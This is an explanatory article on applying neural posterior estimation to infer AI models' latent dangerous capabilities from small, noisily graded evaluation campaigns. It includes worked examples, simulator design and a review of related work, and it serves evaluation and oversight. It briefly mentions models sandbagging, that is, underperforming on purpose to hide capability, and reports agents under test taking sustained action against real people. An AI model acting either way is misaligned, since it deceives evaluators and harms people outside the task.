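# Simulation-based inference for estimating an AI model's dangerous capabilities from few, noisy evaluation runs

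## Capability evaluations and the inference problem

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do things that would help someone cause serious harm, such as breaking into a company's network or planning a biological weapon. Developers and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) run these tests before a model is released, and the results inform decisions about safeguards and release. Decision-makers want to know the model's latent capability, which is how well it can do a kind of task when its ability is fully drawn out. No run shows this directly, and the results usually come from a small number of expensive runs. Simulation-based inference is a family of statistical methods that estimate hidden quantities like this one by using a program that simulates how the data are produced.

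### What evaluators do

Question sets take the fewest resources of any kind of evaluation. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes using language models to grade the answers against marking schemes written by subject experts, and checking the automatic grader against human scores. Agent tasks are more demanding. The evaluator puts the model inside a scaffold (software that gives it tools, a prompting routine and ways to recover from errors) and sets it a job with many steps, often to find a "flag" somewhere in a target computer system. In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help out of the model. Uplift studies are trials with human participants that test whether people do better at a task with the model than with existing tools such as internet search.

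Uplift studies come closest to measuring the harm people worry about, but they are slow, and evaluators can't run one for every danger. Red-teaming is not an adequate substitute. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) points out that red-team reports rarely include a baseline for what a motivated person could manage with a search engine, so readers can't tell from an alarming transcript how much the model contributed.

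An evaluation campaign is all the runs an evaluator makes on one model to judge one capability, together with their tasks, settings and grades. Current examples come from Zero Energy, AISI's hardest cyber range, which simulates a corporate network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that the two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run with their cyber safeguards disabled. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) puts the total for GPT-6.2 Astra at only 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra finished 11 before an infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reported, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

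### Why the results are few and unreliable

A single run can be cheap. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, runs with a limit of 50 million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Evaluations become expensive because they need many tasks and several attempts at each. Higher success rates also require much larger budgets. Each doubling of the tokens raised the success rate by roughly the same amount, so each further gain of that size costs about twice as much as the one before. AISI acknowledged that its samples were too small to estimate true success rates precisely. Evaluations that need experts are even scarcer. AISI's most thorough tier of testing can take several weeks, and red-teamers usually try each scenario only once.

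Grading also adds errors. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 commercial models on chemical and biological dangers and compared an automatic judge with three human experts, who agreed closely with one another. On a 100-point scale, the judge scored the models 23.8 points higher than the experts did for resisting manipulation, making the models look safer, and 18.4 points higher for how usable their harmful output was, making them look more dangerous. The judge roughly preserved the experts' ordering, and Jin and colleagues use it only to rank models.

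Runs can be missing because they crash, as one did on Zero Energy, or because testing stops. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after an incident in which agents under test took sustained action against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that most testing could resume.

### Reasoning from a failed search

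Suppose someone has lost a key and thinks there is a 50% chance it is in the kitchen drawer. That 50% is the prior, the probability before any evidence. A quick search would find the key 60% of the time if it were there, and never if it weren't. These figures give the likelihood, the probability of the observed result under each possibility.

The rummage finds nothing. Out of 100 such households, 50 have the key in the drawer, and the rummage misses it in 20 of them. It also finds nothing in the other 50, which don't have the key there. So the key is in the drawer in 20 of the 70 households where the rummage finds nothing, and the posterior, the probability after the evidence, is about 29%. If the rummage had found the key, the posterior would have been 100%.

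Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the stated things are true. If this person says "29%" on many such occasions, the key should be in the drawer on about 29% of them. It won't be if they have misjudged how often a quick search finds a key that is in the drawer. If the search finds it only 20% of the time, the correct posterior is 44%, and the person's estimate is wrong even though their arithmetic is right.

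*A Bayesian epistemology for LLM evaluation* applies the same reasoning to language models, inferring a hidden ability from performance on a task. Performance also depends on circumstances unrelated to the ability, and the posterior has to average over those. A low score therefore makes it less likely that the model has the ability but doesn't rule it out.

### Why success shows more than failure

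Barnett and Thiergart (2024) make the standard argument in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. Success on a task sets a lower bound on a model's capability, but failure sets no upper bound, because evaluators have no principled way to tell whether their elicitation was good enough. Elicitation is the prompting, tools, training and compute they use to draw out a model's best performance. Their main example is GPT-4 Turbo, which at first exploited only 5% of the buffer-overflow vulnerabilities in a security benchmark. With a new scaffold, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when it had several. The first result had a large elicitation shortfall, which is the difference between what a model can do and what an evaluation campaign draws out.

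Compute has a similar effect. AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that around 8% of the institute's narrow cyber tasks were solved only with a budget of 10 million tokens or more. No model used fewer than 30 million tokens to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulated network attack, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. AISI treats a score as a lower bound if the success curve is still rising when the evaluation stops. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model levelled off within its usual budget, so too few tokens are unlikely to explain a failure there. Even when the curve is flat, a better scaffold might raise the score, or the model might be underperforming on purpose (sandbagging).

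Kaur (2026), who works at the research lab of the security company APIsec, uses the likelihood ratio in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* to show how much weaker the evidence from a failure is than the evidence from a success. The ratio is how much more probable a result is if the model is dangerous than if it isn't. When the question is whether a model can produce some harmful output at all, a reproduced success from a procedure with a 5% false-positive rate multiplies the odds by 20, while a failure to find a very rare behaviour barely changes them.

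But Kaur's framework also shows that failing to elicit a dangerous capability is some evidence that the model lacks it. In a hypothetical case where a procedure would succeed 90% of the time against a dangerous model and 10% of the time against a safe one, one failure cuts the odds of danger by a factor of nine. For common harms, a clean record can outweigh a bad result. If the worrying rate is one harmful answer in a hundred and the acceptable rate is half that, 520 clean answers carry 1.4 times as much evidence as a single harmful answer among the 520. The weight of a failure depends on how likely the evaluator was to succeed if the capability was there. Nobody knows that probability well for frontier models, which seems to be the real difficulty behind Barnett and Thiergart's argument.

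Successes also need careful interpretation. When its Astra model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software vulnerabilities into working attacks, OpenAI worried that test material might have leaked into training, a problem known as contamination. OpenAI's *path to astra* describes a replacement test of only 20 recently disclosed vulnerabilities. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on it, so in this case the worry didn't overturn the finding.

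### From ability to a probability of success

To reason backwards from results, an evaluator needs a model of how ability produces them. The usual choice comes from item response theory, which psychologists developed for scoring exams and which Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, applied to language models. In its two-parameter form,

P(success) = logistic(a(θ − b)), where logistic(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

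Here θ is the model's ability and b is the task's difficulty, on the same scale. The positive discrimination parameter a sets how sharply the chance of success rises as ability passes difficulty. When θ equals b, the chance is 50%. With a = 1, a model whose ability is one unit above the difficulty succeeds 73% of the time, and with a = 2 it succeeds 88% of the time.

The formula shows that a perfect score can leave a model's ability very uncertain. Suppose a = 1 and a model makes 12 independent attempts at tasks of equal difficulty. If its ability is one unit above that difficulty, it will succeed in all 12 about 2% of the time. At three units the figure is 56%, and at five units it is 92%. Twelve successes therefore nearly rule out an ability one unit above the difficulty, but barely distinguish three units from five. AISI had this problem with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, whose success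 rates on its longest narrow cyber tasks were so close to 100% that the upper error bars on their estimated abilities became very large. Similarly, twelve failures leave it uncertain how far a model's ability is below the difficulty of the tasks.

If θ stands for latent capability, the runs reflect θ minus the elicitation shortfall, which is the capability the evaluators failed to draw out. A string of failures therefore fits a weak model just as well as a strong model that the evaluators handled badly. Distinguishing the two requires an assumption, preferably supported by evidence from outside the runs, about how large shortfalls tend to be.

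### The proposal, and whether anyone has tried it

In the proposed method, the evaluator writes a simulator that takes assumed values for hidden quantities, such as latent capability, elicitation shortfall and the grader's error rate, and generates the results of many thousands of simulated campaigns. The evaluator then trains a neural network on these examples to infer a posterior over the hidden quantities from a set of results. Given the results of the real campaign, the trained network outputs the posterior for the real model.

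Statisticians call this neural posterior estimation. *Amortized Data Borrowing with Exchangeability-Aware Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) gives its two main advantages. It requires only the ability to simulate, which helps when a campaign involves retries, crashed runs and erratic graders, because a likelihood formula covering all of these would be hard to write. It is also amortised, meaning that the evaluator runs the simulations and trains the network once, after which each new set of results takes a single pass through the network. Cognitive scientists already analyse experiments this way, as *Testing and Improving the Robustness of Amortized Bayesian Inference for Cognitive Models* (2024) describes. The danger is that the network can give a precise but wrong answer if real evaluations produce results differently from the simulator (simulator mismatch).

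As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published an application of simulation-based inference to dangerous capabilities. Researchers know how the method behaves from other sciences and know about elicitation, grading and missing runs from AI evaluation, so any claim that combines the two is an extrapolation.

Several projects come close to this approach. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023) infers a single system's capabilities from its own results, without needing a population of other systems for comparison. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) also produces a posterior for one AI agent, using a conventional sampling algorithm. It leaves out the tasks the agent never attempted, which is harmless if a server crashed but can bias the estimate if runs tend to go missing when the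 model is doing well or badly. Jin and colleagues fit an item response model to hazardous knowledge, and *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* does so for safety benchmarks, but neither uses a network trained on simulations. *CENTRY* (2026) uses a learned posterior, but over risk states inferred from a system's interactions, such as a confident, unsourced answer about combining medicines. It doesn't estimate what a model could do at its best.

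The nearest plan is a 2024 funding proposal by Laurence Aitchison of the University of Bristol and Desi Ivanova of the University of Oxford, posted on Manifund, a site where donors fund charitable projects. They proposed treating the capabilities of language models as latent variables, to be inferred from a record of which models answered which benchmark questions correctly. A school maths problem, for instance, requires both understanding the text and doing the sums. A model that lacks a capability should do badly on every question that needs it, so patterns of shared failure would reveal what the capabilities are. A hierarchical Bayesian model (one that estimates many related quantities together) would estimate the list of capabilities, which ones each question requires and which ones each model has, with uncertainties for all three.

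The AI safety researcher Neel Nanda gave the project the minimum requested, $18,500 for computing, largely on a recommendation from the evaluation group Apollo Research. He doubted whether evaluators would adopt a complicated method and whether they could afford the data. He also thought someone would have to label each question with the capabilities it used. Aitchison replied that the method would infer the capabilities and people would interpret them afterwards. He said it might also detect signs of contamination and sandbagging. The plan relied on many models answering many questions, whereas an evaluator may have only a dozen runs on one new model.

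No paper on latent capabilities seems to have come of it. At the start of December 2026, a reader's question about results on the project page had gone unanswered there for about four months. The two applicants did publish a related paper with Sam Bowyer, though its acknowledgements don't mention the grant. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tens of thousands of small evaluations with known success rates and measured coverage, the share of intervals that contain the true value. The usual error bars, based on the central limit theorem, were too narrow. Even with 100 questions, 95% intervals contained the true value 92.5% of the time, and they have zero width when a model gets everything right.

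A simple Bayesian interval did much better. Assuming every success rate was equally likely beforehand, GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs give a range of about 75% to 99.8% for its success rate on Zero Energy at AISI's settings. The same calculation would give a low range for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it would not help determine whether the model could have succeeded with a better scaffold.

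## How neural posterior estimation works

In the lost-key example, counting imaginary households gave the posterior. The same idea works for an evaluation campaign. We can simulate many campaigns with different hidden values, keep those whose results match the real results, and see which hidden values produced them. But a campaign with dozens of runs has so many possible results that hardly any simulation will match exactly. Neural posterior estimation (NPE) avoids the need for exact matches by training a neural network on all the simulated campaigns, so that the network can interpolate between them.

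### The algorithm

Let θ now stand for all the hidden values together, not just the model's ability, and x for all the results of a campaign. Deistler, Boelts and colleagues (2025), in *Simulation-Based Inference*, a practical guide to the field, divide the method into four steps:

1. Draw a set of hidden values θ from the prior.
2. Run the simulator with those values to get made-up results x. Repeat both steps thousands of times.
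3. Train a network that takes x and outputs a probability density q(θ|x), adjusting its weights to minimise the average of −log q(θ|x) over the simulated pairs.
4. Feed in the real results. The output approximates the posterior.

The evaluator knows the correct θ for every simulated campaign, so this is ordinary supervised learning, except that the network outputs a distribution instead of a single guess. The loss is low when the network puts a lot of probability near the θ that produced x. Training does not use the real results.

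Deistler and colleagues illustrate the method with a simulated ball throw, where θ is the angle and x is the distance, with noise from wind and measurement error. They trained a network on 1,000 throws. The posterior for a distance of 13 metres has two peaks, because a low throw and a high throw can both land there, while a throw in between would go further. A single best guess would hide the fact that two different angles fit the data, just as it would hide the fact that a string of failed evaluation runs can have more than one explanation.

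### Why minimising the loss gives the posterior

Papamakarios and Murray (2016), in *Fast ε-free Inference of Simulation Models with Bayesian Conditional Density Estimation*, introduced the method and proved that it finds the exact posterior when simulations are unlimited and the network is flexible enough. Thiele (2026), in *Machine Learning Techniques for Astrophysics and Cosmology*, gives a short derivation. With enough simulated pairs, the loss approaches

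L = E[−log q(θ|x)],

where E is the average over all the pairs that the prior and the simulator can produce. Adding and subtracting the log of the true posterior p(θ|x) gives

L = E[log p(θ|x) − log q(θ|x)] + E[−log p(θ|x)].

The term E[−log p(θ|x)] doesn't involve the network, so training can't change it. What remains is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the true posterior to the network's version, averaged over the possible results. For any particular x, this divergence is

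KL = ∫ p(θ|x) log[p(θ|x) / q(θ|x)] dθ.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true posterior and q(θ|x) is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The loss is therefore lowest when q(θ|x) equals the true posterior for all the results the simulator can produce. Training needs only simulated pairs of θ and x, so nobody has to calculate the true posterior.

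The divergence becomes very large if q is close to zero where the true posterior isn't. Training therefore discourages a network from ruling out a capability too hastily. Many older methods of approximating a posterior minimise the divergence in the opposite direction, which penalises this mistake much less.

### A check against a known answer

Suppose a model fails all of 10 independent runs on one task. Let θ be only its success rate at the campaign's settings, and assume every rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand. The formula that Bowyer and colleagues use for small evaluations gives the exact posterior. After s successes and f failures, the posterior is Beta(1 + s, 1 + f), which here is Beta(1, 11). Its density is 11(1 − θ)^10 and its mean is 1/12, or 0.083. The success rate is below 0.24 with 95% probability.

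Counting gives the same answer. Out of 11,000 simulated campaigns, about 1,000 will have no successes, and θ will be below 0.24 in about 950 of those.

To see how training gets there, imagine a very limited network that can only output densities of the form b(1 − θ)^(b − 1), so that training has to choose b. Averaged over the simulated campaigns with no successes, the loss works out as

(b − 1)/11 − ln b.

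The loss is smallest at b = 11, the correct answer, where it equals −1.49. With b = 1 the network returns the prior whatever the results are, and the loss is 0. With b = 50 it puts 95% of the probability on success rates below 0.06, which is far too confident, and the loss is 0.54, worse than if it had ignored the results.

A real network is much more flexible and must fit all eleven possible numbers of successes at once. An evaluator should check that it reproduces the 0.083 and the 0.24 before trusting it with harder problems. This check tests only the inference, not the elicitation.

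### What the guarantee assumes

The derivation assumes unlimited simulations, a sufficiently flexible network and real results that resemble the training data. *The Statistical Accuracy of Neural Posterior and Likelihood Estimation* (Frazier, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) studies how much these assumptions matter. If the network can't represent the true posterior, some error remains however many simulations the user runs. The paper also shows that the number of simulations has to grow faster than the number of observations.

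In one of their tests, the hidden value was the rate at which microscopic flaws occur in a block of steel. With 1,000 observations and 1,000 simulations, the network's 80% intervals contained the true rate in 97% of 100 repetitions, so they were much too wide. With a million simulations, the 80%, 90% and 95% intervals contained the true rate in exactly 80%, 90% and 95% of repetitions. With about 32,000 simulations, the results were close to that, at 84%, 93% and 98%.

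Simulating a million campaigns would be feasible for evaluators, because a campaign might have a hundred runs and a simple simulator needs only a few random numbers for each. With too few simulations, the network can overfit its training data, which tends to make it overconfident. There doesn't seem to be a good rule for choosing the number of simulations in advance. Most successful applications have needed at least a few thousand, but Deistler and colleagues found no significant correlation between the number of hidden values and the number of simulations across 106 published applications.

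Training only makes the network accurate on average across simulated campaigns, so more compute doesn't help if the real results are unlike the training data.

### Density estimators and summary networks

Neural posterior estimation usually uses two networks, trained together. A summary network condenses the results into a short list of numbers, and an inference network turns that list into a distribution over the hidden values.

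Papamakarios and Murray used an inference network that outputs a mixture of several bell curves. Normalising flows have since become the standard choice, as *Amortized Data Borrowing with Exchangeability-Aware Neural Posterior Estimation* notes. A flow draws a random number z from a bell curve and passes it through a chain of invertible functions whose shapes depend on x. Stretching a region to twice its width halves the density there, so by keeping track of the stretching the flow can calculate its output density exactly:

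log q(θ|x) = log N(z) + log|dz/dθ|,

where N is the density of the bell curve and z is the starting point that the flow turns into θ. (With several hidden values, the derivative becomes a determinant.) This is the quantity that the loss requires, and drawing a sample takes one pass through the network.

Flows restrict the network's design because their functions have to be invertible. Diffusion models, which many image generators use, start from random noise and remove it gradually, and the network that guides each step can have any design. Flow matching also builds up a sample in many small steps, typically using 50 to 100 network evaluations. Both methods can represent more complicated posteriors than ordinary flows, but calculating a density with them is slow.

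*BayesFlow 2* (Kühmichel, Olischläger and colleagues, 2026) describes a Python library that offers all of these, and reports that a network for a problem with four hidden values trains within minutes on 10,000 simulations. An evaluation simulator might have a similar number of hidden values, so an ordinary flow is probably enough. Thiele says that flows remain common in astrophysics for the same reason, which is that the posteriors are usually simple. Newer alternatives include the Simformer, which learns the joint distribution of hidden values and results and can therefore handle missing data.

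The summary network should reflect the structure of the results. If a model makes ten attempts at a task under identical conditions, the order of the attempts carries no information, so the posterior shouldn't depend on it. A DeepSet ensures this by applying the same small network to each run and averaging the outputs. Averaging discards the number of runs, so the evaluator has to supply it separately. Otherwise 0 successes in 10 runs would look the same as 0 in 100. A SetTransformer compares the runs with one another using attention, as language models do. It takes more computing but can pick up more complicated relationships between runs.

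The order of the runs matters if the evaluators improve the scaffold halfway through or the model keeps notes from one attempt to the next. The simulator then has to include the change, and the summary network needs the time of each run as an input.

### Amortised and sequential training

An amortised network has to be trained on simulations that cover the whole prior. This effort is most worthwhile when there are many datasets to analyse. *Neural Methods for Amortized Inference* (Zammit-Mangion, Sainsbury-Dale and Huser, 2024) gives the example of a NASA satellite that takes about a million measurements of light spectra a day, each requiring its own estimate of carbon dioxide. AI evaluations produce far fewer datasets, so speed may seem a minor advantage here.

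But amortisation makes checking much easier. Testing calibration means analysing hundreds of simulated campaigns with known answers. Evaluators will also want to check whether the conclusion holds when they leave out a suspicious task or change the prior. With BayesFlow 2, they can make the width of the prior an extra input, so that one network gives answers under many priors. This would be especially useful for the elicitation shortfall, where the choice of prior could decide the result.

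Sequential training instead focuses on one set of real results. After a first round, the user draws new hidden values from the rough posterior, simulates again, retrains the network and repeats. *Sequential Neural Likelihood* (2018) explains that this is useful because the network needs many training examples close to the real results, and getting enough of them from the prior can take a very large number of simulations.

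Because the hidden values in later rounds no longer come from the prior, the output needs a correction. Papamakarios and Murray multiplied the network's density by the ratio of the prior to the distribution they had drawn from. In a toy problem, this gave an accurate posterior with 1,800 simulations, while the amortised version used 10,000. However, the sequential network was accurate only near the observed value, whereas the amortised one worked across a wide range. *Automatic Posterior Transformation for Likelihood-Free Inference* (Greenberg, Nonnenmacher and Macke, 2019) then made it possible to draw hidden values from any distribution in the later rounds and to use flows.

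Sequential training can cut the number of simulations by a factor of ten or more, but it makes calibration tests impractical because the user would have to repeat the whole procedure for every test case. For this reason, Thiele thinks amortised methods suit many problems in cosmology better, even though simulations there take a lot of compute. The argument is stronger for evaluation campaigns, as long as the simulator is a statistical program that takes little compute. If the simulator had to run real language models, sequential training would look much more attractive.

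### When another method is better

Approximate Bayesian computation (ABC) is essentially the counting method. It keeps only the simulations whose results fall within some tolerance of the real ones. The ten-run example needs no tolerance, because one simulation in eleven matches exactly. With 100 different tasks there are 2^100 possible patterns of success and failure, so the evaluator has to reduce the results to a few numbers or accept loose matches, which usually make the posterior too broad. In the steel test of Frazier and colleagues, ABC needed over ten million simulations, more than ten times as many as the largest NPE run. ABC is still a good choice for a small campaign whose results can be summarized by a few counts, because it doesn't involve training a network, which can go wrong.

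Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) moves step by step through the possible hidden values, spending time near each value in proportion to its posterior probability. Ordinary MCMC needs a formula for the likelihood. But as Kühmichel and colleagues point out, if the chain converges, it gives the correct posterior for the assumed model, even when that model describes reality badly. NPE doesn't guarantee this, because its neural network may respond to unfamiliar input with something that isn't the posterior of any model.

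So MCMC is the better choice for an evaluator who can write down the likelihood and has only one campaign to analyse. This probably covers many campaigns, because the item response formula gives a likelihood and a constant rate of grading errors only changes the probability of a recorded success. NPE becomes worth the effort when the likelihood formula is impractical, or when the evaluator wants to repeat the analysis hundreds of times.

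Neural likelihood estimation trains a network to output the likelihood, q(x|θ), and then uses MCMC to get the posterior. The evaluator can change the prior without retraining the network. If the runs are independent once θ is fixed, the network only has to learn the likelihood of a single run, and the evaluator can multiply the likelihoods of any number of runs. The evaluator can't combine NPE posteriors this way. As Thiele explains, each posterior already contains the prior, so multiplying ten one-run posteriors would count the prior ten times. An NPE network therefore has to train on whole campaigns of every size it might have to analyse.

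For repeated independent observations, Thiele advises against NPE, and Deistler and colleagues prefer likelihood or ratio estimation unless the user has many datasets to analyse. These objections to NPE seem weaker for AI evaluations, where whole campaigns take little compute to simulate and runs often aren't independent because they share a budget or build on earlier attempts. Frazier and colleagues found that NPE and neural likelihood estimation have similar theoretical accuracy, and favoured NPE because it avoids the MCMC step.

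Neural ratio estimation turns the problem into classification. A network receives pairs of θ and x, some genuine and some shuffled at random, and outputs the probability f that a pair is genuine. With equal numbers of each and perfect training, f/(1 − f) equals p(x|θ)/p(x), and multiplying this by the prior gives the posterior. Each training step takes a third to half as much computation as in the other neural methods, but the method again requires MCMC to draw samples. It makes most sense when computing power is very scarce, which is unlikely for anyone evaluating frontier models.

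Deistler and colleagues recommend using more than one method when the application is important. A decision about releasing a dangerous model would surely qualify.

### Many models and many tasks

Evaluators often have results for several models on the same tasks, and the older models' results help to show how hard the tasks are. Such data are crossed, meaning that each model attempts many tasks and each task has results from many models. Data can also be nested, as when several attempts belong to one task. Statisticians handle both cases with multilevel models. For instance, a multilevel model can treat task difficulties as draws from a common distribution and estimate that distribution along with the individual difficulties. Multilevel models are awkward for NPE because the number of unknowns changes with the number of AI models and tasks, while a standard network has an output of fixed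 size.

*Amortized Bayesian Inference on Multilevel Models of Arbitrary Structure* (Habermann, Radev and colleagues, 30 September 2026) presents a general solution. The user supplies a diagram of how the simulator generates data, with an arrow from each quantity to whatever depends on it, and the software determines which networks to build. The paper's examples come from education, medicine and ecology, but the same structures occur in AI evaluation.

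A diagram of an evaluation would have a single node for task difficulty, regardless of the number of tasks. Graph expansion replaces this node with two copies, each with its own results. Two copies are enough to show whether estimating one task's difficulty requires information about another's, because the simulator treats all the tasks alike.

Graph inversion then works out how to get from the results back to the hidden values. Ability and difficulty are independent in the simulator, but a failed run links them, because if the task turns out to be easy, the model is probably weak. Reversing the simulator's arrows would miss this link. The algorithm instead starts with the results and adds the hidden values one by one, connecting each to the quantities already present that carry information about it. Different orders produce different inverted graphs, so the software lists them all and picks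 the one that leaves the fewest quantities to estimate in sequence. Even a minimal two-level statistical model has five possible inverted graphs, and only two of them allow a single network to handle each group separately.

Crossed data can't be separated completely. If models A and B have both attempted a task, A's result affects the estimate of the task's difficulty, which in turn affects what B's result shows about B. The abilities become independent of one another only when the difficulties are fixed, and the same is true the other way round. The software therefore estimates the members of the smaller set in sequence, each one conditional on those before it, and then uses a shared network to estimate each member of the larger set separately. With 10 models and 200 tasks, this would give

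p(g, θ, b | x) = p(g | x) × ∏ₖ p(θₖ | θ₁, …, θₖ₋₁, g, x) × ∏ⱼ p(bⱼ | θ₁, …, θ₁₀, g, xⱼ),

where θₖ is the ability of model k, bⱼ is the difficulty of task j, xⱼ is the set of results on that task, and g contains shared quantities such as the spread of the difficulties.

Habermann and colleagues compared their networks with Stan, a widely used MCMC program, on three datasets. One contains the effects of coaching on test scores at eight schools. Another records how well 15 annotators agreed when outlining skin lesions in 2,394 images, where annotators are crossed with images. The largest has counts of robins in 6,444 map squares, which are nested in 82 regions and crossed with 31 years. The sampling times in the table are for 4,000 effectively independent draws from the posterior.

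| Dataset | Simulated datasets | Training time | Sampling with the network | Sampling with Stan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coaching | 100,000 | about 1 minute | 0.04 seconds | about the same |
| Skin lesions | 200,000 | about 1.5 hours | 2 seconds | 13 minutes |
| Robins | 1,000,000 | about 12 hours | 4 seconds | 35 minutes |

The networks' posteriors agreed closely with Stan's. For the skin lesion data, which most resemble a table of AI models' results on tasks, training and using a network takes less computing than running Stan each time after about seven analyses. For the robin data, this takes about 21 analyses. All three datasets have likelihoods with known formulas, which Stan requires, so there is less evidence about how accurate the networks are when no formula exists.

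The network's main error was to slightly underestimate how much the robin counts vary between regions and between squares. A similar underestimate of the spread of AI models' abilities could pull the estimate for an exceptionally capable model towards the average, understating a dangerous capability.

The networks are generally reliable only when the number of groups is within the range they were trained on. BayesFlow implements the method, although Kühmichel and colleagues still list the library's multilevel estimator as experimental. Multilevel models also assume that the groups are exchangeable, meaning that nothing known in advance distinguishes one from another. That is often reasonable for tasks of the same kind, but less so for successive frontier models, because a new one is likely to be stronger than its predecessors. A simulator for evaluations would have to include this expected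 improvement, for example by letting expected ability rise with release date or training compute.

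## A simulator of an evaluation campaign, worked through

A network trained by neural posterior estimation can learn only what its simulator contains, so most of the evaluator's judgement goes into writing the simulator. A simple version that covers elicitation, grading and missing runs needs five steps, with θ now meaning only the model's latent capability:

1. Draw a latent capability θ and an elicitation shortfall δ, once for the whole campaign.
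2. Draw a difficulty b for each task.
3. For each run, draw a real success or failure, with success having probability logistic(a(θ − δ − b)).
4. Pass the outcome through an imperfect grader, which records a pass or a fail.
5. Delete some of the recorded results.

The program saves θ and δ along with the incomplete table of passes and fails. Each repetition gives one training example.

### Capability and shortfall

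Suppose a = 1, θ = 2 and every task has difficulty 1. With no shortfall, the model succeeds on 73% of runs. With a shortfall of one unit it succeeds on 50%, and with three units on 12%.

The program draws δ only once per campaign because many elicitation problems affect every run. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten governments and their AI institutes, gives several examples: a provider may serve a compressed version of the model, someone may misconfigure the template that formats its conversations, or safeguards may cause subtle refusals. These problems are hard to spot in average scores, and extra runs don't cancel them out as they would random variation.

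The prior for δ is the hardest input to justify. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from July 2025, cites research in which better elicitation helped as much as multiplying the training compute by five to twenty. That shows how large the shortfall can be before evaluators try to reduce it, but the simulator needs the shortfall that remains afterwards. Evaluators' records of what they tried, which both documents ask them to report, could help. If scores were still rising with each round of tuning when the money ran out, the prior should allow for a large δ. If the last several rounds made no difference, a narrower prior seems reasonable, although a sandbagging model could produce the same pattern.

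Tuning also uses up tasks. The International Network's guidance suggests two to five items for first experiments and, as a rule of thumb, 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final evaluation. With 40 tasks, that leaves 8 to 12 for the final evaluation. The tuning and final tasks need to be separate because prompts can overfit to the tuning tasks, raising scores there without drawing out more of the general ability. An evaluator who wants to include the tuning runs in the analysis should give them a separate δ.

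### Grading errors

A grader can fail a valid solution or pass an invalid one. Let p be the real chance of success on a run, q₁ the share of real successes that the grader passes, and q₀ the share of real failures that it fails. The chance of a recorded pass is

r = q₁p + (1 − q₀)(1 − p).

With q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.98, a model that never succeeds still gets a pass on 2% of runs, and one that succeeds on 32% of runs gets a pass on about 30%.

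*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) reverses this relation to estimate the true pass rate from an observed rate p̂ as (p̂ + q₀ − 1)/(q₀ + q₁ − 1). If no run passes, the corrected rate in this example is −2.3%, which is impossible. The simulator can't produce a negative rate because it works forwards from abilities to grades.

Evaluators also don't know the error rates exactly. Suppose people check 20 failed runs and find that the grader passed one of them. If every error rate was equally likely beforehand, there is a 95% probability that the rate of false passes is between about 1% and 24%. At the upper end, a model with no ability would appear to succeed on nearly a quarter of runs. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that corrected estimates and their intervals can become unstable when the human-checked set is this small. The evaluator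 can draw a new error rate from the plausible range for each simulated campaign, and the network will learn to give wider posteriors.

A judge's scores need correcting even when they agree closely with human grades. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) simulates researchers using raw judge scores to test for differences. For many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk of finding a difference that didn't exist was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". Presumably a small, consistent bias shows up more clearly when there is little random disagreement to hide it. Arawjo's software, evalstats, uses prediction-powered inference. In its basic form, this method takes the judge's average score over all the answers and adds the average gap (human score minus judge score) on the answers that people also graded. The software doesn't report results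 with fewer than 15 human labels. A campaign of 12 agent runs falls below that limit, but people can grade all 12.

For larger campaigns, AISI has a framework that estimates the grader's bias and the model's performance together. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, treat each score as the result of an underlying quantity

φ = β₀ + β₁X,

where X is +1 for the automatic grader and −1 for a human, so the gap between them is 2β₁. Further terms can test whether the grader favours long answers or models from its own family. Because the analysis is Bayesian, it gives a distribution for each bias, which an evaluator could use as the simulator's prior for grading errors. The paper's worked examples use simulated scores.

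On this scale, a lenient grader has the same effect as a smaller elicitation shortfall. Regrading the transcripts can distinguish the two, but it can't show what the model would have done with a better prompt.

Grading errors also cluster by task. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) audited Terminal-Bench 2.0, an extensively reviewed set of 89 command-line tasks, and found defects in 28. On five tasks, repairs raised pass rates from at most 15% to over 50%. These repairs were mainly to the grading code, which had often rejected valid solutions. Other repairs lowered scores by removing credit for invalid solutions.

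A simulator that applies errors independently to each run would miss grading errors that affect every run of a task. Suppose a model always succeeds and the grader wrongly fails 10% of runs at random. The chance that ten runs in a row are all recorded as failures is then one in ten billion. If the 10% comes instead from one task in ten having a grader that fails every run, there is a 10% chance that all ten runs on a randomly chosen task are recorded as failures. The simulator should therefore draw some of its grading errors once per task, and evaluators should spread their runs over several tasks.

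### Missing runs

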